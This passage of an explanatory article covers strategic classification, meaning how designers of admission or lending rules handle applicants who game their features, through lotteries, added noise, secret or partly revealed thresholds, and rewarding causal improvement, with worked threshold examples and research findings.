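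A designer may also be tempted to abandon the lottery. If the lottery works, nobody has changed their features, so the designer could get every decision right by switching to a threshold of 60. Braverman and Garg proved that this temptation exists for every lottery that is more accurate than all fixed rules. But if people expect the switch, they will start gaming again. Having several designers makes the problem worse. An applicant with a 10% chance at each of ten universities that draw lots independently has a 65% chance of getting into at least one.

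Braverman and Garg suggest making the features noisier instead, for example by limiting what information a university may see. Noise can also reduce the gain from each extra point, and a university cannot undo the noise after applicants have made their decisions. They give examples in which noise makes decisions both more accurate and fairer between groups. The amount of noise has to be right, though, and if applicants aren't gaming the features, noise can only reduce accuracy.

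### Why revealing the draw can help

Revealing the result of the lottery before people choose their features can be better for the designer than keeping it secret. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, studied a designer who classifies people one after another and learns from mistakes. They cite an earlier result that hiding the chosen rule can leave the designer with regret that grows in proportion to the number of people, while revealing it allows much slower growth.

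Qualified people may need to know the rule to pass. Suppose a qualified applicant has time to earn any one of ten certificates, and each possible rule accepts a different one. If the designer reveals the rule, the applicant earns the right certificate. Otherwise, the applicant has to guess and will probably fail. Choosing the rule at random still protects a designer who then reveals it, because an adversary who decides which applicant comes next must do so before the rule is drawn.

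Gaming also makes it harder to learn from past cases, because the designer sees only the changed features. One of Hutton and colleagues' methods accepts everyone in a small, randomly chosen share of rounds. Nobody has a reason to change their features in those rounds, so the designer sees the real ones. With 10,000 applicants and a million candidate rules, the method accepts everyone in about 4% of rounds. Approving all those loans might be expensive for a lender.

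A more elaborate version keeps regret within a constant factor of √(T ln N) for T applicants and N rules, the same rate as without gaming. But if one of the rules would make no mistakes, no randomized method can do better over a long enough run than a lower bound already known for deterministic methods. The results require the designer to know which changes people can make.

### Secret and partly secret rules

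Secrecy can backfire for the same reason. Suppose the designer sets a threshold of 70 to allow for gaming but doesn't publish it, and applicants believe it is 60. Qualified people between 60 and 70 expect to pass, so they do nothing and are rejected. People between 50 and 60 raise their scores to 60 and are rejected too. The rule misclassifies 10% of people, but it would misclassify nobody if everyone knew the threshold.

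Geary and Gouk describe work by Ghalme and colleagues (2021), who call such a loss of accuracy the price of opacity. In their model, people estimate a hidden rule from decisions they have observed. They found that the loss can be considerable under certain assumptions.

A designer can also reveal only part of the rule. Cohen and colleagues (2024, also summarized by Geary and Gouk) studied how to choose what to reveal to people who already have beliefs about the rule. Suppose the threshold is 60 and the designer announces only that it is somewhere between 60 and 80. If applicants consider every value in that range equally likely, an extra point within it raises their chance of passing by 5 percentage points. That increase is worth $50 to them, but the point costs $100, so nobody buys points and the threshold of 60 classifies everyone correctly. If the designer had published the exact threshold,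 it would have misclassified 10% of applicants.

This works only until applicants find out that people with a score of 60 always pass. An unsuccessful applicant could also reasonably complain that they hadn't known what was required.

In Kenya, hiding the standard rule reduced its error. Participants who had to guess what the app rewarded changed their behaviour in the right direction in 38.5% of the cases measured, compared with 75.4% when they saw the rule. But participants never had to guess the rule for a characteristic after they had seen a rule for it, which limited what they could learn. Real borrowers can share what they learn for years, so secrecy would probably protect a lender less.

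### Rewarding real improvement

Some of the changes people make to pass a classifier also make them more qualified. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) distinguishes causal features, which affect the outcome the designer cares about, from proxies, which are only correlated with it. Studying harder to get into a university makes a student a better candidate, but moving to a weaker school for a higher class rank does not.

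If coaching really improved ability, the threshold of 60 would no longer cause errors. Everyone between 50 and 60 would become qualified by reaching it. If only half of each added point were real, the best threshold would be 65. A person with a score of 55 could just reach it and would end up with a true ability of 60, while people below 55 would stay where they were. In general, if a share r of each added point is real, a threshold of

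70 − 10r

misclassifies nobody, and 10r% of the population becomes qualified. The designer needs to know r, and past data on scores and abilities do not reveal it. They show that people with high scores are able, but not what happens to the ability of someone who raises their score. The title of a paper by Miller and colleagues (2020) sums up the difficulty: *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*.

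The experiment in Kenya measured how rewards changed behaviour, but not whether the new behaviour changed anything else. A lender could test this by rewarding a random group of customers for saving regularly and then checking whether they repaid more of their loans than other customers did.

People can fake even a causal feature. Knowledge improves both an exam result and a student's later work, but a leaked answer sheet improves only the exam result. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) also objected to using only features with a theoretical link to the outcome. Doing so amounts to assuming that people can't manipulate those features at all and can manipulate all others with no effort. In their later simulations, leaving out the most manipulable behaviours lost useful information and sometimes made predictions worse.

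### People who do not react as predicted

Most of these results assume that people know the rule, calculate their best response and carry it out. Podimata points out that people seldom know the whole rule, and that researchers have not agreed on how to model what people do know. People also differ in how well they understand a rule, which can put one group at a disadvantage even if changing their inputs is equally hard for everyone.

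In the original threshold example, suppose that only a share s of the people who would profit from buying points do so. A threshold of 60 then misclassifies 10s% of people, because some unqualified people get in. A threshold of 70 misclassifies 10(1 − s)%, because some qualified people don't raise their scores. If s is 30%, the errors are 3% and 7%, so a designer who assumed that everyone would game the rule would misclassify more than twice as many people as one who ignored gaming. The higher threshold is better only if more than half of those who would profit buy points, and no threshold in between has a lower error than the better of the two.

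One way to model uncertainty is to give each person a range of beliefs about the rule and let them choose the change with the best expected result. Björkegren and colleagues note that if the rule is linear and people care only about expected money, vagueness makes no difference on average. If people dislike risk, a vaguer rule reduces gaming, but it also defeats the purpose of telling people how the designer judges them.

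Another approach is to estimate from data how much people differ in their reactions. When Björkegren and colleagues left unexplained differences in gaming ability out of their model, it predicted the errors of the disclosed rules no better than assuming nobody would react. Allowing for moderate differences improved the predictions, but allowing for very large ones made them worse than ignoring gaming.
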